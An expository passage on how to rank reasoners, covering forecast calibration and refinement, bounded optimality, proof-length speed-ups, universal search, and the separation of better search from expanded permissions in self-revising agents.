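The best argument for calibration is that people can use a calibrated forecast without knowing anything about the forecaster. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, imagine a traveller who arrives in a new city and hears the chance of rain. Locals may have learned from experience which forecasts call for an umbrella. If the forecasts are calibrated, the traveller doesn't need that experience and can carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above, say, 70 per cent. The threshold can be as low as 20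 per cent or as high as 99 per cent, depending on how much the traveller minds getting wet.

The same holds inside a company where one team forecasts and another decides. Foster and Hart describe an online retailer that used an uncalibrated sales model for years. Its buyers had learned to order more than the model suggested. When the retailer switched to a neural network that was calibrated and more accurate, it lost money until the buyers adjusted.

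Foster and Hart (2025), in *Proper Calibeating*, measure the benefit in terms of regret. Suppose a user always takes the option that is best according to the forecast. For each forecast, one option would have done best over all the days with that forecast. Regret is the average amount by which the user fell short of these options. It equals a calibration score in which the user's own losses replace squared error. If K tends to 0, regret also tends to 0 for every user whose possible gains and losses are bounded. The farmer could have declined every bet, so the whole daily loss of 1.05 was regret.

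Checking calibration requires only the forecasts and the outcomes, so someone deciding whether to trust a reasoner can do it without following the reasoner's thinking. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used calibration to assess political and economic pundits. He found that optimists gave a 65 per cent probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15 per cent of the time, while pessimists gave 70 per cent to bleak scenarios that came true 12 per cent of the time (recounted in Foster and Vohra, *Calibration*, 2011).

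Calibration also gives verdicts where accuracy dominance gives none, as with the distant digits of π. Over a long run of them, someone who always gives "it is a 7" a probability of 0.1 will be well calibrated if 7 keeps turning up as often as it has so far, and someone who always says 0.9 will not. (Logical inductors are calibrated in a limiting sense on mathematical questions.)

### What coherent forecasters expect of themselves

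Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated. The forecaster has one probability function for everything they might observe, and each day's forecast is the conditional probability of rain given what they have learned so far. A tester selects which days to check and can use anything known before the day's weather, including the forecast. Among the days selected so far, let f be the fraction that were rainy and m the average forecast.

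The forecaster assigns probability 1 to the claim that f − m tends to 0 if the tester selects infinitely many days.

The proof defines the error on a selected day as the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each error has an expected value of 0, whatever has happened before. The proof then multiplies the first error by 1, the second by 1/2, the third by 1/3 and so on, and adds the results. No error has a variance above 1/4, so the variance of the weighted sum is never more than (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/4, or about 0.41. A standard theorem about such sums implies that the weighted sum converges to a finite limit, so the ordinary average of the errors tends to 0. If the tester selects the days with forecasts near 0.3, the forecaster is therefore calibrated at 0.3.

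This led Dawid to write that "my confidence in the universal applicability of the theory of coherence is shaken". Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, but a coherent one gives long-run miscalibration a probability of 0. Dawid accepted a form of Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability 0 to anything that might really happen. Coherence also prevents forecasters from correcting their errors. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that they think tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not, and 80 per cent of a long series of maximums exceed it. Under the forecaster's probability function, these results are independent tosses of a fair coin, so the record gives no reason to name a higher temperature tomorrow, and a forecaster who corrects for it is incoherent.

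He advised treating one's own probabilities like the output of a statistical system, and modifying or replacing them when they clash with the record. He admitted that nothing guarantees this incoherent process will give better results.

Joseph Kadane replied that the theorem is not troubling, because no finite record contradicts a claim about a limit. He added that a complete probability function already includes a response to every possible record, so someone who had specified one would have no reason to change it later. But he also pointed out that no human can specify such a function. His reply therefore defends an ideal reasoner but doesn't solve Dawid's problem for actual forecasters.

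Psychologists often conclude that miscalibrated people are irrational. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst describes a test in which 200 people answered questions such as whether Denver or Phoenix has more inhabitants. Their average confidence was 75 per cent, but only 45 per cent of their answers were right. The inference that they were irrationally confident assumes that we should expect rational people to be calibrated on such a test, and Dorst argues that this assumption is often false.

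In one of his examples, an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. You should be 60 per cent confident of heads on each toss, but either all ten tosses will land heads or none will. You are therefore certain to be miscalibrated even though you have made no mistake.

According to Dorst, the inference from miscalibration to irrationality works under two conditions. The first is that if you learned how confident a person's evidence entitled them to be, on average, in a group of answers, you would be that confident in each answer. The second is that once you knew this average, learning whether some of the answers were right would not change your confidence in the others. The urn example violates the second condition. The first fails if, for example, you know that the person studied geography from an outdated textbook.

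The results of a test can also undermine the first condition. Suppose Calvin is 80 per cent confident in each of 50 answers. You think the average confidence his evidence supports is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60 to 99, and you call him substantially overconfident if it is below 75. You then learn that 70 per cent of his answers were right, which raises your probability that he is substantially overconfident from 37.5 to 78 per cent. But if you also learn that the test was tricky, so that rational answers on it would be right 10 percentage points less often than their confidence suggests, the same result lowers your probability to 22 per cent. Dorst thinks that how often a person was right on the whole test is evidence about how tricky the test was, and that researchers should compare people's miscalibration with what they would expect from a rational person.

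A traveller who only needs a usable number can ignore why a forecast was wrong, because the forecast is wrong even if the reasoner wasn't at fault. The reason matters when two reasoners have answered different questions, since harder questions can make the better reasoner look worse.

### Calibration without knowledge

No deterministic method of forecasting rain is calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Any such method fails if it rains on every day with a forecast below 50 per cent and stays dry on all the others. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence. This is true even if an adversary picks each day's weather knowing the forecaster's method and the whole record, as long as the adversary can't see that day's random choice.

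Foster and Hart found a simple method for doing this. The forecaster chooses from a grid of allowed forecasts, such as 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on. For each one, the forecaster keeps a running total of the rainy days that were given that forecast, minus the number of rainy days it implied.

1. If some forecast has a total of exactly 0, announce it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little. There is always such a pair, because a forecast of 0 can't have had too little rain and a forecast of 100 per cent can't have had too much.
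3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make their totals cancel on average.

Suppose it has rained on 6 of the 10 days with a forecast of 40 per cent, which is 2 too many, and on 9 of the 20 days with a forecast of 50 per cent, which is 1 too few. The forecaster now announces 40 per cent with probability 1/3 and 50 per cent with probability 2/3. The sum of the squares of these two differences then grows by an average of 0.42 if it rains and 0.35 if it doesn't. If the forecaster were certain to announce 40 per cent, an adversary could make it rain, and the sum would grow by 2.76. Choosing at random keeps the differences small compared with the number of days, and the remaining error shrinks as the grid of allowed forecasts becomes finer.

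Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the forecaster repairs the past record and predicts nothing. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that, against such an adversary, the calibration error of randomised methods does not in general shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts.

The theorem undermines calibration as a test of expertise, because a person who knows nothing about the weather can pass. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that such a person can still pass, on any sequence, when the test also checks the forecasts on selected days, such as those that follow rain. This holds for all such checks that a computer could carry out. Sandroni then proved a much more general result about tests that end after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1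 − ε, whatever those probabilities are, then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass with at least the same probability, whatever happens.

Foster and Vohra review some ways round this result. One is to limit computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that reads the sequence of outcomes as a number followed by a list of its possible factors. It fails any forecaster who did not give a high probability to correct factorisations when they appeared. To pass without knowing the true probabilities, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, and no efficient general method for doing that on ordinary computers is known. Another way is to compare forecasters with each other. If one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison can identify that expert within a fixed time, but if neither does, both may be able to pass.

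Classic calibration also requires that the announced forecast not affect the weather, which is a problem when people act on an adviser's forecasts. Foster and Hart therefore propose "continuous calibration", which groups nearby forecasts using weights that change smoothly. A forecaster can guarantee continuous calibration without randomising, even if everyone sees the forecast before acting.

### Calibration and refinement

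A calibrated forecaster can be useless, and the Brier score shows why. Consider all the days with the same forecast x, and let ā be the fraction of them that were rainy. With v equal to 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, each error can be split into two parts:

> v − x = (v − ā) + (ā − x).

When one squares this and averages over the days in the group, the cross term vanishes, because v − ā averages to 0. The average of (v − x)² is therefore ā(1 − ā) + (ā − x)². The first part measures how mixed the days in the group are, and the second how far the forecast is from the frequency. Averaging over all groups gives

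> B = R + K,

where B is the Brier score, K the calibration score and R the refinement score. A low refinement score means that the forecaster sorts rainy days from dry ones well. Changing the numbers on the groups affects K but not R, as long as different groups keep different numbers.

Foster and Hart illustrate this with a place where it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. The scores below are for an even number of days.

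| Forecast on odd days | Forecast on even days | K | R | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecasters in the first two rows are both perfectly calibrated, but only the first is informative. The forecaster in the last row is miscalibrated but still has a much better Brier score than the one who always says 50 per cent. Anyone who noticed the pattern in the last forecaster's predictions could turn them into perfect ones. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

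DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, ranked calibrated forecasters by how refined they are. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if adding random noise to A's forecasts can produce forecasts that are calibrated and have the same frequencies as B's. For example, one can imitate a constant forecast of 50 per cent by ignoring a perfect forecaster's predictions, but one can't recover those predictions from the constant forecast. This ranking is the Blackwell order applied to calibrated forecasters, so the more refined forecaster is at least as good for every user. Some pairs of forecasters remain unranked.

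*Proper Calibeating* gives an example of how this happens. Over ten days, five of them rainy, Beth gives a 0.2 chance of rain on five days and 0.8 on the other five. Carl gives 0.5 on six days, 1 on two days and 0 on two days. Both are perfectly calibrated. If a ticket that pays $1 when it rains is priced at 50 cents, someone who follows Beth gains $1.50 over the ten days and someone who follows Carl gains $1.00. At 80 cents, Beth's follower can only break even, while Carl's gains 40 cents.

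Whether Beth or Carl is more accurate also depends on the measure. Carl has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16. (Foster and Hart count the errors for rain and for no rain separately, which doubles both numbers.) Under the spherical score, which is also strictly proper, the penalty is 1 minus q/√(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Beth's penalty is very slightly lower, 0.1754 against 0.1757. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that any proper score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, but the refinement parts of different scores need not rank forecasters the same way.

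A less refined expert can still add useful information. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, shows that two imprecise experts can predict an event perfectly when their forecasts are combined. Suppose two experts each give an event a probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. Both say 1/4 in one case out of 16, both say 3/4 in nine, and they disagree in six, three each way. If the event happens exactly when they agree, each expert is calibrated. Someone who hears both can predict the event with certainty, and should expect it even when both say 1/4.

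### Gaining calibration without losing refinement

A forecaster with expertise could become calibrated by using the randomised method, but only by ignoring what they know about the weather. Foster and Hart asked whether a forecaster could remove the calibration error and keep the expertise. They call this "calibeating", which means beating a forecaster's Brier score by at least that forecaster's calibration score.

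Calibration is easy to correct in hindsight. If it rained on 40 per cent of the days when a forecaster said 70 per cent, we can replace every 70 with 40, and replace each of the other forecasts with the frequency of rain on the days it was given. The days stay in the same groups, so R doesn't change, while K falls to 0.

Foster and Hart do this in real time with a simple rule. When the forecaster says 70 per cent, the rule replaces that number with the fraction of earlier days with a 70 per cent forecast that were rainy. If the forecaster says 75 per cent on odd days and 25 per cent on even days, the rule gives 100 per cent on odd days and 0 per cent on even days from the third day on.

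The rule works because past averages are nearly as good as final ones. In a group of n days, using the average so far instead of the final average adds at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n to the total squared error, which is no more than ln n + 1. If the forecaster uses N different numbers over t days, the rule's Brier score is at most

> R + N(ln t + 1)/t,

where R is the original forecaster's refinement score. With 11 possible forecasts, the extra term is at most 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of weather and forecasts. The forecasts don't even have to be numbers, since the rule would work just as well with labels such as "a red day". But it needs prompt news of the outcomes, and it needs the labels to repeat.

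The new forecasts may be miscalibrated, so a further forecaster could calibeat them. To prevent this, one can run the randomised method separately for each number the original forecaster uses. The resulting forecasts are calibrated and, apart from a small error, at least as well refined as the originals.

The simple rule also extends to several forecasters. The rule is then to look up the past days when they gave the same combination of forecasts as today and announce the fraction of those days that were rainy. With DeGroot's two experts, this soon leads to perfect predictions, because there are only four combinations. Foster and Hart note that this is a stronger guarantee than matching the best single forecaster. But each added forecaster multiplies the number of combinations. Two forecasters with 11 possible forecasts each have 121 combinations, and the extra term after 10,000 days is then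 up to 0.12.

In *Proper Calibeating*, revised in June 2026, Foster and Hart show that calibeating can depend on the choice of the Brier score, although calibration does not. A forecaster whose K tends to 0 is also calibrated under every bounded proper score. Carl, however, calibeats Beth under the Brier score but not under the spherical score. The simple rule still guarantees calibeating under every proper score whose penalties change at most in proportion to the change in the forecast. The randomised method that tracks the original and new forecasts together is enough to guarantee it under all bounded proper scores.

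### A miscalibrated adviser that improved people's calibration

An adviser's numbers can also affect how people reason after the adviser is gone. In an experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged new images without feedback or the AI.

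All of them saw predictions from the same image classifier, which was right about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 100 and varied how the predictions appeared:

- The "original" group saw the classifier's own probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system and had a calibration score of 0.036.
- The "recalibrated" group saw corrected probabilities, which were more extreme and had a calibration score of 0.005.
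- The "categorical" group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the original group became better calibrated. Its average calibration score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' scores hardly changed. At the start, about 70 per cent of participants' answers were on the right side of 50 per cent, and that share rose by roughly 3 percentage points in all three groups. The original group did not clearly improve more than the others at telling blasts from non-blasts.

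To find out what the original group had learned, the researchers corrected everyone's judgements for general over- or underconfidence and compared them in the Blackwell order. The final judgements were barely more informative than the early ones, and the gain looked no larger in the original group. So these participants had learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells called for less certainty. This helped because almost half of all answers at the start were at most 10 per cent or at least 90 per cent.

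The recalibrated display is better calibrated than the original, and it is the better choice for someone who needs a probability to act on. The two displays sort the images almost equally well, since the correction keeps them in the same order. Yet these novices learned more from the worse-calibrated display. This was probably because they were overconfident, and people who are too cautious might learn more from the other display. The experiment covered one task in a single session, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other tasks. The researchers also warn that their result does not justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. They recommend keeping the calibrated probability available and saying openly when a display has been altered for teaching.

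## The view that a better reasoner needs less computation

The criteria so far ignore how long a reasoner takes. Consider a program that writes out every string of symbols, shortest first, and keeps those that are proofs in ZFC. It eventually lists every theorem of ZFC, so by the criterion of proving more truths it is as good as any mathematician who relies on those axioms. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, it has to check about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings to get through all those that are 1,000 symbols long.

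The best reason to count computation is that every real reasoner has a deadline. A chess player loses when the clock runs out, and a doctor has to choose a treatment while it can still help. There are several ways to turn this into a criterion. B may be better than A because:

- B gives the same answers as A, takes no longer on any question and takes less time on some.
- Within a fixed budget of steps, B correctly answers every question that A does, and at least one more.
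- On a given machine, B has a higher expected result than A over the situations it is likely to face.

Plain trial division finds the smaller factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 at its 193,707,720th division. Results that go back to Fermat and Euler show that every prime factor of this number has the form 134k + 1 and leaves a remainder of 1 or 7 when divided by 8. A program that tries only such divisors finds the same factor at its 722,790th division. Within a budget of one million divisions, only this program finds the factor.

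Other pairs of programs are harder to rank. Suppose one program takes n³ steps on a problem of size n and another takes 1,000n². Computer scientists usually compare growth rates, so they would prefer the second program, which is faster whenever n is above 1,000. But with a limit of a million steps, the second program can only handle problems up to size 31, while the first can handle problems up to size 100.

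### The best program for a given machine

Someone who has to choose one program for a particular computer needs the criterion based on expected results. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call a program bounded-optimal for a machine M if no other program that runs on M has a higher value:

> l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l that M can run.

V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on M, averaged over a set E of environments using the designer's probabilities.

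They prefer this to two older ideals. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it would have to calculate instantly. A calculatively rational program eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started. A chess program of this kind chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. Its move is computable but not feasible, because no program on that machine can produce it in time. Choosing the best sequence of calculations for each decision doesn't solve the problem, since that choice takes time too.

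A bounded-optimal program is feasible by definition. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess. Nobody knows which one, so Russell and Subramanian prove their results for simpler machines that run ready-made decision procedures. Each procedure has a running time and a quality, and the machine acts on the best recommendation it has at the deadline.

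In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The last column of the table is for a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds.

| Program | Deadline known to be 6 s | Deadline known to be 10 s | Deadline unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
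| 7-second procedure | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the deadline is known, the best program is always the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. Running a quick procedure before a slow one can be better when the deadline is unknown. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter in which the next letter may arrive before the machine has read the current address. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

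As the table shows, changing the deadline can change which program is best. To get more general results, Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if there is some constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, its worst result on a machine k times as fast is at least as good as any other program's worst result on the original machine. They construct programs that have the property under many kinds of time pressure. But the definition puts no limit on k, so a program can qualify even if it needs a machine a billion times faster, which would make it of little use under a deadline.

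### Shorter proofs from stronger theories

A reasoner that produces proofs needs at least enough time to write each proof down. Logicians usually measure the length of a proof by counting its symbols. In 1936, Gödel announced that moving to a stronger theory can enormously shorten the proofs of sentences already provable in the weaker one.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later proved a general version. Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic, and φ a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes. Then for every computable function f, T has a theorem whose shortest proof in T is longer than f(m), where m is the length of the theorem's shortest proof in T + φ. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) checks this result in Lean.

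To see why, suppose some computable f did limit the increase for every theorem. For any sentence A, the theory T + φ proves "φ or A" in a few lines, because φ is an axiom. If T also proves "φ or A", then f lets us calculate a limit on the length of its shortest proof in T, so a program could check whether T proves it by searching every string up to that length. But T proves "φ or A" exactly when T + ¬φ proves A. The program could therefore decide what T + ¬φ proves, which is impossible for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic.

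The sentences in this argument are artificial. More natural examples are the sentences Conₙ(PA), which state that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with n or fewer symbols. If PA is consistent, it proves Conₙ(PA) for every particular n, since there are only finitely many strings to check. Pavel Pudlák found proofs with a length polynomial in n, which is much shorter than checking every string (*Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) builds on this result). Harvey Friedman showed that proofs in PA can't be much shorter than this, because they need at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε above 0.

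Pudlák points out in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) that PA + Con(PA) has the general statement as an axiom, so it only has to substitute n. For n = 10¹⁰⁰, that takes 333 binary digits and a fixed number of other symbols, whereas PA would need at least 10⁵⁰ symbols if ε were 1/2. So adding even the weakest reflection principle can make a reasoner faster as well as stronger.

However, someone still has to find the short proof. A richer theory gives a search program more steps to try at every stage, so it may take longer to prove sentences that the new axioms don't help with.

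### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987, the philosopher George Boolos published a vivid example of proof speed-up. It has five premises about a function f, a property D and an operation s, which one can think of as adding 1:

1. f(n, 1) = s(1)
2. f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x)))
3. f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))
4. D(1)
5. If D(x), then D(s(x)).

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), where 5 is short for s(s(s(s(1)))).

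On ordinary numbers, f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x 2s, each the exponent of the one below. So f(3, 4) is 65,536, f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

The conclusion follows in first-order logic, where "every" and "some" apply only to individuals. The obvious proof starts with D(1) and applies premise 5 repeatedly until it reaches D(f(5, 5)). Boolos proved that every derivation in a standard textbook system has at least f(4, 4) symbols (recounted in Ketland, 2025, *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*). Without the cut rule, which lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it, the number of steps is comparable to f(5, 5) (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022, *Who Finds the Short Proof?*). This larger figure is the relevant one for most automated provers, because they are built on systems without cut (*Mathematical Proof Assistants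 for Teaching Logic*, 2026).

Second-order logic can also quantify over sets of individuals, which shortens the proof to a page or two. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and contains s(x) whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set.

1. N is itself inductive, so it contains 5.
2. If y is in N, then f(1, y) is in N, by premises 1 and 2.
3. If f(x, y) is in N for every y in N, then so is f(s(x), y), by premises 1 and 3.
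4. Therefore f(x, y) is in N for all x and y in N, and in particular f(5, 5) is in N.
5. By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set. This set includes everything in N, so f(5, 5) has property D.

Ketland wrote the argument out for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, once in eighteen lemmas that follow Boolos's sketch and once in fourteen that read more like ordinary mathematics. Isabelle verified each lemma quickly. Benzmüller and colleagues tested whether automated provers could find the lemmas themselves. Several did when given a definition of "inductive" and one other definition, and with a slightly different hint the prover E needed only a few milliseconds. None of the provers found a proof without such help, so the speed-up depends on one good definition that they could not invent themselves.

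### Speed without new claims

Adding second-order logic to a first-order theory gives it no new first-order theorems, so Boolos gained only speed. ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that conservatively extends PA, gives the same kind of benefit. Its axioms, listed in *Classical Predicative Logic-Enriched Type Theories* (2009), are the basic axioms of arithmetic, an induction axiom for sets, and axioms by which every arithmetical formula defines a set.

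*Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019) explains how logicians compare the lengths of proofs in two theories. One theory has a super-polynomial speed-up over another if no polynomial bounds how much longer the other theory's proofs must be. ACA₀ has a much larger speed-up over PA. *Lévy-Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀* (2026) calls it hyperexponential, meaning that no fixed stack of exponentials bounds it either.

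ACA₀ can give shorter proofs than PA because it can reason about sets that record which arithmetical sentences are true up to a given level of complexity. It can use these sets to prove the limited consistency statement that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than a tower of n 2s, and the number of symbols it needs grows only polynomially with n. By Friedman's result, PA's own proof of this statement must be at least as long as a fixed power of that tower.

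Gödel–Bernays set theory has the same relationship to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. It adds classes, such as the class of all sets. It proves no new theorems about sets alone, but it shortens some proofs by more than a tower of exponentials of any fixed height.

Some conservative extensions shorten proofs very little. WKL₀ consists of a weak theory called RCA₀ plus the principle that every infinite tree of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. For the sentences where it is conservative, it shortens proofs at most polynomially. The amount of shortening also depends on the starting theory. Ramsey's theorem for pairs states that if you colour every pair of whole numbers red or blue, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs in one colour. According to *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size* (2020), adding this theorem to RCA₀ gives at most a polynomial speed-up, but adding it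 to a slightly weaker theory gives an iterated exponential one. *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size* (2026) proves that a weaker consequence of the theorem is enough to give this kind of speed-up.

David Hilbert wanted to use abstract mathematics as an instrument for reaching concrete results. In *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, Richard Zach suggests proof length as one measure of such an instrument's usefulness. On this view, someone who accepts Peano arithmetic (PA) but doubts that infinite sets exist can still let an adviser reason in ACA₀.

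The argument doesn't help a trustor who insists on proofs in PA. PA can prove that ACA₀ is conservative over PA, so a short ACA₀ proof of A lets the trustor conclude that PA proves A. But because of the Löbian obstacle, the trustor still can't conclude A itself without finding the long PA proof.

### Why there may be no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no best program, even if memory is unlimited. In his lecture notes *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), Leonid Levin states the theorem for an exponential speed-up. For some yes-or-no problem, any program that solves it in t(x) steps can be replaced by one that takes roughly log t(x) steps on all but finitely many inputs. The new program can be replaced in the same way, and so on forever. The theorem also holds if the logarithm is replaced by any other computable function that grows without limit, however slowly.

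The usual construction lists all programs p₁, p₂, p₃, … and fixes a very fast-growing function h. For each input n in turn, it looks for the first program pᵢ, with i < n, that it has not yet crossed off and answers within h(n − i) steps. If it finds one, it defines the correct answer for n as the opposite of pᵢ's answer and crosses pᵢ off. Any program pᵢ that solves the problem must therefore take more than h(n − i) steps on all but finitely many inputs.

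But if you already knew which of the first k programs the construction ever crosses off, and at which inputs, you could store this in a finite table and run only the later programs, each for less than h(n − k) steps. A larger table makes the solution faster. The faster programs exist, but there is no general method for finding them, because no program can produce the correct table for every k.

This rules out a best reasoner for some problems, but one program can still be better than another. These problems are also artificial. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports a widespread belief that no natural problem behaves this way.

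### Universal search

For problems whose solutions are easy to check, Levin found a single method whose running time is within a constant factor of the best program's. It runs all programs at once, giving each program of L bits a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the time, and checks every output. If an L-bit program would find and check a solution in t steps, Levin's method needs at most about 2ᴸ · t steps.

The factor 2ᴸ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so the method is optimal in the usual sense of growth rates. In practice, it is far too slow unless the best program is very short. If the best program for factoring numbers is 1,000 bits long, the method may take 10³⁰¹ times as long as that program.

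Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduces the multiplying factor to 5. His algorithm starts with some program p* that solves the problem, perhaps very slowly, and runs three processes side by side:

- One process uses 10 per cent of the time to go through all proofs, looking for proofs that some program p always gives the same answer as p* and takes at most t_p(x) steps on input x.
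- Another uses 10 per cent to calculate these time limits for the current input.
- The last uses 80 per cent to run the program with the lowest limit so far. It restarts with twice as many steps whenever it runs out, and stops when it gets an answer.

For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

> 5·t_p(x) + d_p·(time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p.

The constants d_p and c_p don't depend on x. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and Volker Strassen's method takes about a constant times n^2.81 steps. Starting from the schoolbook method, Hutter's algorithm would come within a factor of 5 of Strassen's on large enough matrices. It would do the same for any faster method that has a proof, even one that nobody has thought of.

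Blum's theorem doesn't contradict this, because Hutter's algorithm considers only programs that it can prove correct. The difficulty is the size of c_p, which is roughly 2 to the power of the length of the proof in bits. If the proof takes 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, c_p is above 10³⁰⁰⁰. Hutter admits that these constants are "tremendous". He also notes that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, since they give nothing precise to prove.

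It follows that a very short program can always be nearly the fastest. Hutter's algorithm is short, apart from the specification of the problem, and a longer program with a proof can beat it by at most a constant factor on large enough inputs.

### Searching better and being allowed to do more

When an AI system rewrites itself and then solves more problems on a test, it may be finding acceptable solutions more quickly, or it may now be able to submit solutions that the old rules excluded. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separates these two explanations for agents whose work has to pass a checker.

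An agent has some support (permissions and help) by default, and the rules may allow it more. Its native reach is the set of tasks for which the checker would accept some solution with only the default support. Its closure frontier is the set for which the checker would accept some solution with any support the rules allow. Neither set depends on how likely the agent is to find a solution.

Under Lu's containment theorem, a successor's native reach lies inside the old agent's closure frontier if two conditions hold. First, the old rules could have allowed every record of work that the successor may submit by default. Second, any such record that is enough for the successor's checker to accept a solution to a task would also have been enough for the old checker.

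The proof is elementary, as Lu says, but the theorem clarifies what a claim of new ability requires. One has to find a solution whose record the old rules prohibited or the old checker would not have accepted, and show that the old agent had no other acceptable solution.

Lu illustrates this with small programs that combine 4 or 8 yes-or-no inputs in a tree. Each node applies AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The starting program uses AND everywhere, and the agent has to change nodes until the program matches a target. By default it may change one of the nodes directly above the inputs. The old rules could let it change all the nodes in that row, and the new rules could let it change every node in the tree. The checker compares the program with the target on every combination of inputs and returns the first combination where they differ.

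One search method tries candidates in a fixed order and does not use these counterexamples. The other stores them and skips any candidate that gets one of them wrong. Lu ran both methods on every reachable target in 16 different orders, for a total of 36,864 pairs of runs.

| Inputs | Nodes the agent may change | Reachable targets | Mean checker calls without feedback | Mean checker calls with feedback |
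|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Lowest row | 9 | 5 | 2.94 |
| 4 | All | 27 | 14 | 4.27 |
| 8 | Lowest row | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| 8 | All | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

In the largest case, which accounts for 34,992 of the pairs, feedback cut the mean number of checker calls from 1,094 to 10.42, and no run with feedback needed more than 35. But feedback didn't change which targets the agent could reach. A true counterexample never rules out a correct program, so both methods always end with the same program.

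Changing the permissions made new targets reachable. For example, one target gives 1 if the inputs in the left half are all 1 or the inputs in the right half are all 1. An agent that may change every node can put OR at the top and leave the rest as AND. Under the old rules, the top node must stay AND. Suppose the left inputs are all 1 and the right inputs are all 0. AND, OR and XOR each turn two 0s into a 0, so the right half of the tree gives 0 whatever the agent does there. The top node then gives 0, but the target gives 1. No program allowed by the old rules computes this target, so a better search could not have found one.

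Lu's numbers overstate the saving in computation. The feedback method still has to compare each candidate with the stored counterexamples until it reaches the correct one, and Lu doesn't count this work or the preparation of the candidates. The method is clearly better by the criterion of less computation only if calls to the checker account for most of the work.

The experiment also used no neural network, and neither method learned to improve itself. The checker needs a complete table of correct outputs, which doubles in size with each extra input. Blind search is a weak baseline. The results therefore don't show how much feedback would help a coding agent that works from ordinary descriptions, or whether such an agent's successors would keep improving.

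A trustor who can't prove that a successor is better has to test it. Lu gives a rule for comparing two versions on new pairs of tests. If the chance of a mistake is limited to 5 per cent and 16 independent comparisons each have a winner, the rule accepts the successor only if it wins at least 13. If the two versions were equally good, the successor would win that often about 1 per cent of the time.

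The tester has to pick a new test for each candidate. Suppose there are 100 possible tests, and each of 100 candidates passes a different one. If the tester picks one test at random and uses it for all of them, one candidate is certain to pass, even though it would fail the other 99 tests.

### What self-revision can add when time is unlimited

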